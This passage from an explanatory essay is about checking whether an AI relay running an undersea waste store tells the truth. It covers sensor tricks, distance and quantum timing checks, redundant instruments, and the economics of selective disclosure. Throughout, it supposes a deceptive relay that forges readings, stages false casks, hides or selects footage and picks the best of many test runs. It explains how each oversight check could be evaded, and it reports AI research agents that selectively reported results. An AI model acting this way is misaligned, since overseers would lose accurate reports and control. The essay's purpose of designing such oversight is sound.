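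The store suits this method in one respect, because the seabed has no daylight to drown out the code. An old recording would carry an old code. A screen placed in front of camera 7 would emit its own light, so the casks shown on it would be missing from the code image.

However, Michael and colleagues designed the method mainly against people who edit a video afterwards, whereas the relay is present while the lamp flickers. It could read the code with a light sensor next to the lamp and make its screen flicker in step. The code varies only a few times a second, so a delay of a few milliseconds wouldn't show. If there were several lamps with different codes, the relay would have to fake how the casks look under each one, including the shadows. That is harder, but a relay with a detailed three-dimensional model of the store could probably do it.

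The researchers also found it especially hard to detect edits that change how much light a surface reflects but not its shape. This weakness matters a great deal here, because retouching a thin dark crack to match the paint around it is very nearly that kind of edit. The cameras would still need to sign their pictures, and the overseer would have to control the lamps and keep the codes secret. Drifting silt would make the analysis less reliable too, because motion blurs the code image.

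### Random changes to the controls

Sensor readings need protection against replay as much as pictures do. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It recorded normal sensor readings and played them back, so the plant appeared normal to its operators while the centrifuges were failing.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli had proposed a defence against replayed readings the year before. In *physical watermarking*, the controller adds small random changes to its commands, for example to the speed of a pump, and checks the readings for their effects. A replayed recording contains the effects of earlier changes, so it doesn't match the current ones.

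The controller has a mathematical model of the process, which it uses to predict each reading from the earlier readings and the commands, including the random part. The difference between the actual and predicted reading is the *residual*, *z*. The detector adds up the residuals over the last *T* readings:

*g* = Σ *z*ᵢᵀ *P*⁻¹ *z*ᵢ,

where *P* describes how much the residuals normally vary and how they vary together. The alarm sounds when *g* exceeds a threshold. With a single sensor whose residuals normally have variance σ², this becomes *g* = Σ *z*ᵢ²/σ², which averages *T* when all is well.

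Suppose each random change has variance *q* and moves only the next reading, by *b* times its size. During a replay, the reading reflects an old random change and the prediction reflects a new one. The two changes are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the residual rises from σ² to σ² + 2*b*²*q*. The average of *g* therefore rises from *T* to *T*(1 + 2*b*²*q*/σ²).

If *b*²*q* is half of σ², a replay doubles the average. With 100 readings and a threshold of 150, normal operation would set off the alarm in about one window in 1,000, and the detector would catch about 97% of replays. A larger watermark would let the detector catch replays sooner but would disturb the process more.

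The defence assumes an attacker who can only record and replay. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that it fails against attackers who also work out a model of the system and use it to evade the detector. At the store, the relay runs the pumps and has years of data on how they behave. If the overseer sends the random changes to the relay as ordinary commands, the relay can calculate what an untampered sensor would show and report that.

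The overseer would need a separate emitter, such as a sealed heater in the vault that follows a schedule the relay can't read. The sensors would also have to sign their readings. Otherwise, the relay could measure the heat itself and forge readings to match.

### Timing the reply

In *distance bounding*, the overseer limits how far away a device can be by timing its reply to an unpredictable challenge. As Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini (2013) explain in *Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties*, the overseer measures the round-trip time and subtracts the time the device needs to process the challenge. Half of what remains is the one-way travel time. If *t* is the round-trip time, *p* the processing time and *c* the speed of light, the distance is at most

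*d* = *c*(*t* − *p*)/2.

Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a reply that arrives one microsecond later allows about 150 metres of extra distance each way. The clock must be precise, because an error of one nanosecond changes the distance limit by 15 cm. The overseer also can't trust the relay's stated processing time, *p*. If the relay declares one microsecond but its chip needs almost none, the device can be 150 metres further away than it appears. The safe choice is to set *p* to zero and accept a looser limit.

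The relay can't beat the limit by replying early, because it doesn't yet know the challenge and can only guess. If the overseer sends random bits one at a time and expects an immediate answer to each, the chance of guessing 20 in a row is about one in a million.

Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini studied whether the fading of a signal with distance could replace the clock. This works against a lone device that claims to be closer than it is. But if the device has an accomplice nearby, the accomplice can forward every message in both directions without the overseer noticing. Timing helps because forwarding adds delay, and they show that no protocol without timing can prevent this attack unless something limits how much the accomplice can receive.

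Distance makes this difficult at the store. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a challenge sent along 300 km of cable returns after 3 milliseconds at the earliest. A signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could cover 450 km each way in that time, so the overseer can conclude only that the device is within 450 km. Sound travels well under water, but the relay could pick up a sound pulse and send it on by cable, far faster than sound, making a distant device seem close.

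With a sealed timing unit among the casks, the overseer would know that the chip holding camera 7's key was within a few metres of the unit, as long as the relay couldn't tamper with the unit's clock. They still wouldn't know what the camera was pointed at.

One timing unit measures distance but not direction, and even two units can't verify a position if cheats cooperate. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the cheats place one device near each unit. Each device copies the challenge it receives and sends the copy to the other. Both then work out the answer and send it to the nearer unit on time. The replies seem to come from a point between the units, though there may be nothing there.

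Their remedy works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The device under test and one verifier each hold one particle of an entangled pair, whose measurement results are linked. Challenges from both sides determine how the device must measure its particle. Over many rounds, the results match more closely than cheats outside the target area could make them match. In an experiment with verifiers 195 metres apart, the method narrowed the device's location to a region 4.53 times smaller in volume than an ordinary protocol with the same delays could.

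The verifiers have to trust their clocks, distance measurements and records, but not the quantum equipment. The experiment's guarantee also assumes that the cheaters share almost no entanglement beforehand. Kavuri and colleagues prove that longer challenges can protect against cheaters who share more.

### What faster computation changes

Several of these tests work only if the relay cannot calculate the right reply, which is risky to assume of a capable AI system.

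| Test | What makes a calculated reply hard | Does faster computation help the relay? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio fingerprint | The size of the simulation, or the number of measurements needed to learn the room | Yes, but collecting measurements still takes time |
| Witness chip | The difficulty of predicting the chip's answers | Yes |
| Coded light | Faking the scene under every lamp | Yes |
| Watermarked controls | Not knowing the random changes or how the process responds | Yes, mainly in learning how the process responds |
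| Distance bounding | The speed of light | No |
| Quantum position check | The speed of light and the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state | No |

The deadline in the mirror test offers little protection by itself. Light travels about 120,000 km in 0.4 seconds, so a relay with a fast enough connection could use a computer anywhere on Earth. The protection comes from the amount of computation required, and the estimate of a trillion unknowns applies only to a full simulation. The relay only needs an answer that falls within the threshold, and a model that combined some physics with some measurements might produce one with much less computation.

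Tobisch and colleagues expect better neural networks to reduce the data an attacker needs only by a constant factor. If that factor were ten, though, the relay could learn the 20-mirror room in less than six days. The mirrors' motors limit the relay to one measurement every 0.4 seconds, or 216,000 a day. Better software can't raise that limit, but a relay with a workshop might fit faster motors.

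Some chips have also been predicted. Rührmair's 2014 preprint mentions highly accurate models of some silicon PUFs. It also discusses a public version of these proofs, in which the relay itself could make the witness object and everyone could know the object's full description. The overseer would tell the real object from a simulation by how quickly the answers arrived. That would remove the need for a secret enrolment, but the whole test would depend on the simulation staying slower than the object.

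Limits set by physics don't weaken as AI improves, but the tests that use them require trusted equipment close to the scene. Suppose a sealed unit in the vault sends a radio pulse and accepts only echoes that return within 10 nanoseconds. The echo must come from within 1.5 metres, and there is no time for a distant computer to help produce it. The relay could still put a false surface there, and the overseer has to trust the unit's clock. The mirror test needs no trusted equipment at the site but depends on the reply being hard to calculate. At the store, the overseer could use both tests, so that a relay that learned to predict the mirrors would still have to tamper with the sealed unit.

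AI systems may also come to design such tests. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme on how AI agents can deal with one another securely in digital and physical settings. The programme's plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), includes open-source tools, fundamental research and a public contest with multi-million-pound prize funds. It raises the question of whether AI agents can reason about physical security. At the most advanced level it describes, an AI system would find new classes of vulnerability and invent new "cyber-physical security protocols" on its own.

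An overseer could use such a system to design better challenges, but a relay with the same abilities could look for ways around them. The overseer should therefore assume that the relay fully understands the design of every test, and rely only on secrets that can be replaced, such as the list of mirror positions or the code in the lamps.

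## Redundant and independent sensors

Even if a relay learns to beat one test, it can hide a leak in cask 412 only by making enough of the other instruments give false readings that agree with each other. How hard this is depends on how the overseer combines the readings and on what the instruments have in common.

### Combining thermometers that disagree

A thermometer that reads 4.1°C and is accurate to within 0.3°C gives an interval from 3.8 to 4.4°C. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a way to combine such intervals from several sensors when some of the intervals don't contain the true value. The method assumes that at most *f* of the *n* intervals miss the true value, so at least *n* − *f* contain it. The combined interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals.

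Suppose four thermometers on cask 412 give these readings, and the overseer assumes that at most one is wrong:

- A: 3.8 to 4.4°C
- B: 4.0 to 4.6°C
- C: 3.7 to 4.3°C
- D: 7.0 to 7.6°C

The values that lie in at least three intervals run from 4.0 to 4.3°C, so the overseer takes that range as the combined interval. D doesn't overlap it, so D must be wrong.

A subtler false reading does limited damage. If D gives 4.2 to 4.8°C, the combined interval widens to 4.0–4.4°C and D escapes detection, but the combined interval still contains the true temperature, as it must whenever A, B and C are right. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) confirmed this guarantee with a machine-checked proof. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings produce only small changes in its result. In Marzullo's method, moving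 the lower end of D from 4.39 to 4.41°C would drop the top of the combined interval from 4.4 to 4.3°C.

The guarantee no longer holds if the overseer has underestimated *f*. Suppose the true temperature is 4.1°C, A and B are as before, and the relay makes both C and D give 4.3 to 4.9°C. The values that lie in at least three intervals now run from 4.3 to 4.6°C. This range excludes the true temperature, but all four readings overlap the range, so the overseer sees no sign of a fault.

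A faulty sensor can also give an interval so wide that it is consistent with any value. If the overseer can reject such readings, 2*f* + 1 sensors are enough to keep the result usefully narrow despite *f* faults, so three sensors can tolerate one fault. If a false interval can have any width, Marzullo shows that at least 3*f* + 1 sensors are needed to ensure that the result is no wider than some correct sensor's interval, which means four sensors for one fault and seven for two.

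### How many corrupted sensors an estimate can survive

Thermometers in different places don't measure the same temperature, but the laws of heat flow connect their readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors an overseer can tolerate in a system with known connections of this kind. The problem is known as *secure state estimation*. In their model,

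*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* · *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *C* · *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as a list of temperatures, and *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next. *C* describes what each of the *p* sensors measures, and *y* is what the overseer receives. The attacker adds *e*, which is zero for uncorrupted sensors and can take any value for corrupted ones. The attacker can corrupt up to *q* sensors, and these stay the same throughout.

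The overseer can recover the true state from *T* rounds of readings exactly when, for every nonzero *z*,

|supp(*Cz*) ∪ supp(*CAz*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ᵀ⁻¹*z*)| > 2*q*.

Here *z* is the difference between two possible starting states, and supp is the set of sensors in which that difference shows at a given moment. The exponent, *T* − 1, is the number of steps to the last round. For any two states the overseer might confuse, more than 2*q* sensors must each give different readings at some point.

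To see why, suppose that only four sensors can distinguish a cold cask from a warm one, and the attacker can corrupt two. If the cask is warm, the attacker can make two sensors read cold. The overseer would receive the same data if the cask were cold and the attacker had made the other two read warm, so no calculation can tell these cases apart.

The connections between places can matter as much as the number of sensors. A hypothetical vault has three thermometers in its north room and two in its south room. If no heat passes between the rooms, a change in the south shows in only two sensors, and 2 is greater than 2*q* only if *q* is zero, so the overseer can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor. If heat does pass between them, the change eventually shows in all five, and the overseer can tolerate two. The equations contain no measurement noise, though, and in a real vault the effect on the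 north room might be too faint to measure.

The number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate is always less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost every choice of *A* and *C* reaches the highest whole number below half, but "almost every" refers to numbers chosen at random. Real systems are designed, with features such as insulated walls, so the result may not hold for a particular one, and the overseer should check the actual system. That check is hard for a large installation, because the only general method in the paper may have to examine every subset of the sensors.

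A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025), covers what an overseer can still conclude when an attacker has corrupted too many sensors for the true state to be identified. In the paper, a system is *k-sparse observable* if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any *k* are removed. Suppose at most *s* sensors are corrupted. If the system is 2*s*-sparse observable, the overseer can identify the true state, which is the same condition as above. If it is only *s*-sparse observable, the overseer can narrow the possibilities to a finite list that includes the true state. With less redundancy, the list may be infinite.

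Finding the candidate states can take a lot of computation, since the general problem is NP-hard. Simple voting is quick, but Tan and colleagues point out that under a severe attack the state with the most votes may be the attacker's. Their controller instead looks for an action that is safe for every candidate. An overseer whose readings fit both "cask 412 is intact" and "cask 412 is leaking" can likewise send a ship without deciding which group of sensors to believe.

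All of this depends on a limit to how many sensors the relay can corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues count interference with a sensor's communication link as an attack on that sensor. If forty sensors send unsigned readings through one computer that the relay runs, the relay can corrupt all forty.

### What a shared weakness costs

A *common-cause failure* is one event that makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong together. Engineers often estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*. If each sensor fails with probability *Q*, the model assigns a fraction β of that probability to events that strike every sensor at once, and treats the rest as independent. The probability that all *n* sensors fail is then approximately

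β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ.

Suppose the relay can deceive each of three sensors on cask 412 with probability 0.01. If the sensors are independent, it deceives all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If 5% of each sensor's probability comes from a cause shared by all three, the probability of deceiving all three rises to 0.0005 + 0.0095³, or about one in 2,000.

| Sensors | All deceived, fully independent | All deceived, 5% shared |
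|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 2,000 |

When sensors share a weakness, adding copies beyond the second improves reliability very little. Removing the shared weakness helps far more, but the removal has to be thorough. With three sensors, if even 0.01% of each sensor's failure probability comes from a shared cause, the probability that all three fail is double what it would be if they were independent.

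If the overseer accepts a majority reading, the relay needs to defeat only two of the three sensors, and its chance of success rises to about one in 1,300. Requiring all three to agree makes deception harder but produces more false alarms. If each sensor is independently wrong 1% of the time because of innocent faults, about 30 of the 1,000 casks would show a disagreement at every check.

The nuclear industry estimates shared failures from operating experience. Ma writes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of them for the US nuclear regulator. Analysts mostly use models that are more detailed than the beta factor and can distinguish two components failing together from three or four. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) say in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that software lacks the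 operating data needed to make such estimates.

There is no record of AI systems trying to deceive a set of instruments on the seabed, so the 5% is only an illustration. β also means something different when an adversary is involved, because valves in a power station fail together by accident, while a deceptive relay would look for whatever weaknesses the sensors share. The overseer should assume that the relay will eventually use any known shared weakness.

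### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Buying instruments from companies that have had no contact with each other seems a good way to avoid shared faults. *N-version programming* applies a similar idea to software. Separate teams each write a program for the same task, and the computer uses the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

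Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such coincidences, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds. All the common faults appeared in programs from both universities, and Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the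 same places.

Knight and Leveson tested only one small program and caution that the result may not extend to others. They claim that a combination of several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers say that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

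Programs written by different AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. The most widespread mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

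Using a different agent system often didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs from different systems, there were 158 in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced errors. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs per million, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared a mistake.

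Testing can't easily establish that sensors are independent, either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The overseer also can't count shared failures from the readings alone, because when all three sensors on a cask are wrong in the same way, they agree.

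### What the sensors should not share

The overseer can't measure independence directly, so the practical approach is to look for dependencies the sensors share and remove as many as possible. Six of these are particularly important at the store.

| Shared feature | How one event could mislead every sensor | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A fault in one company's firmware hides slow leaks | Makers that use different chips, firmware and calibration laboratories |
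| Power | The relay cuts the supply while it moves a cask | A battery inside each sealed housing |
| Network | The computer that forwards the readings alters or delays them | Signatures made in each sensor, and a second route to land |
| Custody | The same robot cleans and recalibrates every instrument | Sealed instruments that another party services |
| Physical principle | A painted shell satisfies every camera | Instruments that measure weight, heat or sound |
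| Viewpoint | A crack runs down the side that no sensor faces | Instruments on several sides of the cask |

Designers can easily improve one row and neglect another. Three cameras from three makers still work on the same principle, and if they are all mounted on one bracket, they also share a viewpoint. A shared environment can also make instruments fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

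At the store, custody of the instruments matters most, because it can undo the other precautions. A relay that services every instrument has access to both the camera and the scale, even if different companies made them. The overseer should therefore equip each important cask with at least one instrument that the relay's robots never need to touch.

### Different instruments and the same painted shell

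Ten cameras on the north side of cask 412 are little harder to fool than one, because the same painted shell would fool them all. With a different kind of instrument, a forger has to fake another property of the cask. Suppose the contents weigh 2,000 kg and give off 500 watts of heat. If the overseer adds a scale, the shell needs 2,000 kg of ballast. If water flows past the cask at 0.1 kg per second, the real contents warm it by about 1.2°C. To fool a flow meter and two thermometers, the relay would also have to add a 500-watt heater. The warming must also change with the flow, doubling when the flow is halved.

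The overseer can use known physical laws to compare instruments that measure different things. Marzullo's example is a pressure gauge used as a thermometer, which works because the pressure of a gas in a sealed container depends on its temperature. The overseer could convert the pressure inside a cask to a temperature interval and combine it with the thermometers' intervals. The relay would then have to corrupt two quite different devices by matching amounts to support one false temperature. The IAEA pairs a seal with a camera for a similar reason. A later section discusses AI methods that learn what normal agreement among many measurements looks like.

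All these instruments can still agree on a staged scene. If the relay builds a shell with the right shape, ballast and heater, every reading of it is accurate. In the equations of Fawzi and colleagues, the attack *e* is zero, and the overseer recovers the true state of the shell. A sound cask borrowed from another position could also pass. Even sensors that are independent of one another all measure whatever is in front of them. Adding sensors makes such a scene harder to stage, but it also makes the overseer more confident in the scene if the relay succeeds.

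### Sources outside the relay's reach

To expose a convincing substitute, the overseer needs evidence from a source the relay can't control. *Public Domain Treaty Compliance Verification in the Digital Age* (Stubbs and Drell, 2013) describes many such sources for arms control, including commercial satellites, university seismic networks, sensors in ordinary phones and laptops, and the official network that monitors the nuclear test ban, with 337 planned installations. Many people outside the suspected government own or can check these sources, so no one party controls them all.

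Independent sensors can contradict an official account, as they did after the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea on August 12, 2000, with 118 people aboard. Two days later, the navy announced that the submarine had run into technical trouble on August 13, and for months officials blamed a probable collision with a foreign vessel. But seismic stations in Norway and elsewhere had recorded two explosions at the site on August 12, about two minutes apart, the second far larger. In 2002 Russia's own investigation concluded that a torpedo had exploded and set off others.

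The navy controlled the site and the announcements, but not the seismic stations in Norway. Their records showed the time, place and type of event. They couldn't show what had set off the first explosion, so officials could still blame a collision until investigators had examined the wreck.

A crack in a cask makes no such noise. Satellites can't see the seabed, but they can see the ships that visit the store, and a research vessel that the relay doesn't direct could sample the water downstream. Simple accounting on land may provide some of the most useful outside evidence.

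In a *material balance*, the overseer adds what arrived to what was there at the start, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what is there now. If the contractor weighed each cask on land, the relay can't change the opening figure. The closing figure needs a trustworthy scale, and here too shared errors do the most harm. Unrelated errors of about 2 kg on each of 1,000 casks mostly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 63 kg in the total (2 × √1,000). But a scale that always reads 2 kg too high adds 2,000 kg to the total, enough to hide the loss of an entire cask's contents.

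An *energy balance* compares the energy supplied with the energy that known uses should consume. Suppose the store draws 40,000 kWh a month through a cable, and a meter on the shore measures this to within 1%, or 400 kWh. The heater in one false cask uses 360 kWh a month, which is within the meter's error. Thirty false casks would use 10,800 kWh, which the relay would have to explain or offset by using less elsewhere, for example by slowing the pumps. Like the count of robot-hours in the discussion of staging, the balance is better at revealing widespread failure than a single bad cask.

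Outside data can also be false. Stubbs and Drell expect falsified data from public sensors to stand out as long as most of the sensors provide genuine data. Secure state estimation is limited by much the same condition. They think many fake sensors would be easy to notice, but that seems optimistic now that an AI system could invent thousands of plausible ones, each with its own location, faults and history.

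Someone could also alter data from trustworthy stations in transit. GCN reported in 2021 that researchers at the National Observatory of Athens had intercepted the transmissions of common seismic instruments in a laboratory and changed the recorded waveforms. The test-ban network encrypts its links, but university networks may not, so an overseer who relies on university stations should ask whether the data is signed. Stubbs and Drell suggest that owners of public sensors compare the copy of their data in the central archive with the copy at home.

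### When AI systems run the outside sources

Few people have time to read every satellite image or seismic trace, so the overseer may use an AI system for that too. If an AI system also points the satellite and chooses which images to send down, the overseer is relying on a second AI relay.

The two relays may be less independent than they look. If the same model runs the store and reads the satellite images, one blind spot could make it miss a leak at the store and dismiss the oily patch above it as a cloud's shadow. If the model is deceptive, both copies may hide the same thing. Using another company's model for one of the jobs should help, but the coding experiment suggests that the two models could still make some of the same errors. That experiment tested programming, not image reading, so it doesn't show how often that would happen at the store.

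Even if the two systems use different models, they may not be independent if one has seen the other's conclusions. An AI system that has read "all casks intact" in the relay's monthly report may explain away a faint sign of oil. The overseer should have it interpret the images before it sees the report, and the relay should have no way to send it messages. The satellite operator should also keep the original images where other people and other models can examine them, and someone should look at a random sample without AI help. The shore meter is easier to check without AI than the satellite images, since a person can read the dial and do the subtraction by hand.

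## Choosing what is shown: framing, gaps and selected footage

Independent instruments help only if their readings reach the overseer, and a selecting relay decides which readings do. Even if every picture is authentic and fresh and nobody has staged the scene, the relay can mislead through four ordinary choices:

- Where it points the camera. The crack in cask 412 is on the south side, and the camera looks from the north.
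- When it records. The crack lets out bubbles only while the pumps are running, and the relay takes its pictures while they are off.
- What it sends. The relay takes forty pictures and sends three.
- What it puts first. The report opens with twelve flawless casks, and the picture of the crack is number 870 in an appendix.

None of these changes a pixel, so signatures, attestation and depth checks all come out clean.

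The order matters because nobody studies 1,000 pictures with equal care, and AI readers can have the same weakness. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked Agent Laboratory, an AI system that carries out research projects, to choose four test datasets from a list of 20. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it chose the first four on the list, even though the researchers reshuffled the list for every run. The overseer can correct for this by shuffling the pictures before anyone looks at them. The other three choices are harder to correct because they leave the overseer without the necessary picture.

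### Why silence can be bad news

Economists have asked when a seller who cannot lie, but can keep quiet, will reveal everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. Suppose buyers assume that an unlabelled box holds 50. Sellers with more than 50 will then label their boxes, so the unlabelled boxes hold at most 50, and buyers lower their guess to 25. Sellers with more than 25 now label theirs too. This continues until buyers take a missing label to mean an empty box. For the same reason, they take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

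*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. If the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

If this held at the store, the overseer would hardly need to demand pictures. The relay would send every picture of a sound cask to avoid suspicion, and a gap would mean trouble. But the argument has five premises:

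1. The relay can't send a false picture without the overseer finding out.
2. Sending a picture costs the relay nothing.
3. The overseer knows that the relay has a picture of the cask.
4. The relay always gains when the overseer thinks better of a cask.
5. The overseer draws the worst conclusion from a gap, and the relay expects this.

Signed capture supports the first premise, but the others are weaker. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) notes that in Robert Verrecchia's classic model, any positive cost of sending evidence leaves some of it hidden. The paper's own model, in which disclosure is noisy, allows full disclosure if the cost is low enough. Suppose cask condition scores from 0 to 100 are all equally likely, and sending a picture costs the relay the equivalent of 5 points. In the classic model, the relay sends pictures only of casks that score above 10. At exactly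 10, showing the cask is worth 5 to the relay after the cost, and hiding it is also worth 5 because the hidden casks average 5.

The relay may also gain nothing from making a better impression. Suppose the overseer decides only whether to send a ship. If a vague but true statement is enough to keep the ship away, a clear picture of a sound cask is no more useful to the relay, so it can use the vague statement for sound and leaking casks alike. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows that a sender who can prove any true fact may still conceal information, and that the same setting can lead to anything from full disclosure to extensive concealment. The overseer should therefore require full delivery rather than count on suspicion to produce it.

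### Gaps that may be innocent

The third premise is the most likely to fail at the store, because cameras break. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back forecasts that would affect only the share price. In Dye's model, a manager may have no information to disclose, and investors can't tell whether a silent manager has none or is concealing it.

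Let *q* be the probability that the relay has a usable picture of a given cask. The relay hides every picture below some threshold score γ. As *The Kind of Silence* (2022) explains, the sender is indifferent at the threshold between disclosing and keeping quiet, so γ must equal the score that the overseer infers from a gap:

γ = [(1 − *q*) · *m* + *q* · *F*(γ) · *m*_γ] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* · *F*(γ)].

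Here *m* is the average score of all casks, *F*(γ) is the share of casks that score below γ, and *m*_γ is the average score of those casks. The numerator adds up the scores behind innocent gaps and hidden pictures, and the denominator is the total share of gaps.

If all scores are equally likely and *q* = 0.75, the threshold is 33.3. Of 1,000 casks, 250 have no picture, and their scores average 50. The relay hides the pictures of another 250 that score below the threshold and average 16.7. The 500 casks without a visible picture therefore average 33.3, which is what the overseer infers for each of them. That inference is correct on average but wrong about nearly every individual cask.

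If the cameras work 99% of the time, the threshold drops to about 9, and there are only 100 gaps, 10 innocent and 90 due to concealment. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes the general pattern in Dye's model, where the sender discloses more as the probability of having evidence rises. When the sender is certain to have evidence, they disclose everything, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result.

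Most real casks would be sound, so the numbers would differ, but reliable cameras would still leave fewer innocent explanations for gaps in the footage the AI relays. The short log in the example from Lang and colleagues was ambiguous in the same way.

### The best of many tries

The relay can also mislead by trying repeatedly and reporting its best result. Suppose it has to show that a new way of mending seals works, and a useless method passes the pressure test by luck one time in ten. If the relay tests the useless method 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is

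1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

An AI relay can repeat a test and show the overseer only a pass, and the recording of that pass would be genuine. Suppose a working method passes nine times in ten and a useless one passes once in ten. A pass in a single test is then nine times as likely from the working method. If the relay reports the best of 20 tests, a pass is only about 1.1 times as likely, so the overseer has learned almost nothing. A stricter test helps only if the relay cannot easily repeat it many times. If a useless method passes once in 1,000 tries, 3,000 tries still give it about a 95% chance of at least one pass.

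Selection works the same way with pictures. Suppose each picture of cask 412 has a 10% chance of missing the crack, independently of the others. A relay that takes forty pictures has about a 78% chance of getting at least three that miss the crack, and it could show the overseer only those. If the overseer picked three of the forty at random, the chance that all three would miss it would be one in 1,000.

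Milgrom analysed a buyer who has time to examine only *k* of *N* pieces of data. The salesman shows the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This assumption protects the buyer only if the buyer knows *N*. Milgrom suggested studying the case where nobody can verify *N*, but did not pursue it.

Selection doesn't always harm an evaluator who knows about it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the best of several readings with a single random reading. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the best reading is more informative, provided the evaluator knows how many readings the sender took. If errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large positive errors are more common, the best reading is less informative. Roughly, this is because the highest of ten bell-curve errors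 varies only about 59% as much as a single error, which makes it easier to allow for, while the highest of ten exponential errors varies about 24% more than a single one.

According to Di Tillio and colleagues, an evaluator who doesn't know the number of readings tends to do worse. People also don't correct for selection as the theory predicts. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on a related model, participants who judged the evidence departed significantly from the predictions, and those who selected it always benefited from being able to manipulate it.

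Some AI systems already select results this way, without any instruction to mislead. Luo and colleagues gave two AI research systems sets of five finished experiments and recorded which experiment each system chose to report. When the test scores agreed with the training and validation results, one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, chose the experiment with the best training and validation results in 82% of 200 trials and never chose the one with the worst. When the researchers reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, the system chose that experiment in 49% of trials. In some other runs, the systems tested their methods on only part of the supplied data, or on data they had made up, and did not mention this in the paper.

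An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected such flaws with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, which still left about one case in four wrong. Speed makes the problem worse. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that an AI scientist can test hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before anyone corrects the record. A relay with its own workshop and test bench could likewise run many tests on seals before anyone corrected its reports.

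### Records that reveal missing pieces

The overseer can defend against this by making *N* checkable. Five methods help, and each exposes a different kind of omission.

*Sequence numbers* are the simplest way to detect missing recordings. The camera's signing chip numbers every recording and includes the number in the signed data. If recordings 7,413 and 7,415 arrive without 7,414, the overseer knows that one is missing. The counter must never go backwards, even after a power failure, or the relay could reset it and record a replacement under the missing number.

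A *hash chain* ties each recording to all the earlier ones. If *x*ᵢ is the recording with number *i*, the camera computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *x*ᵢ)

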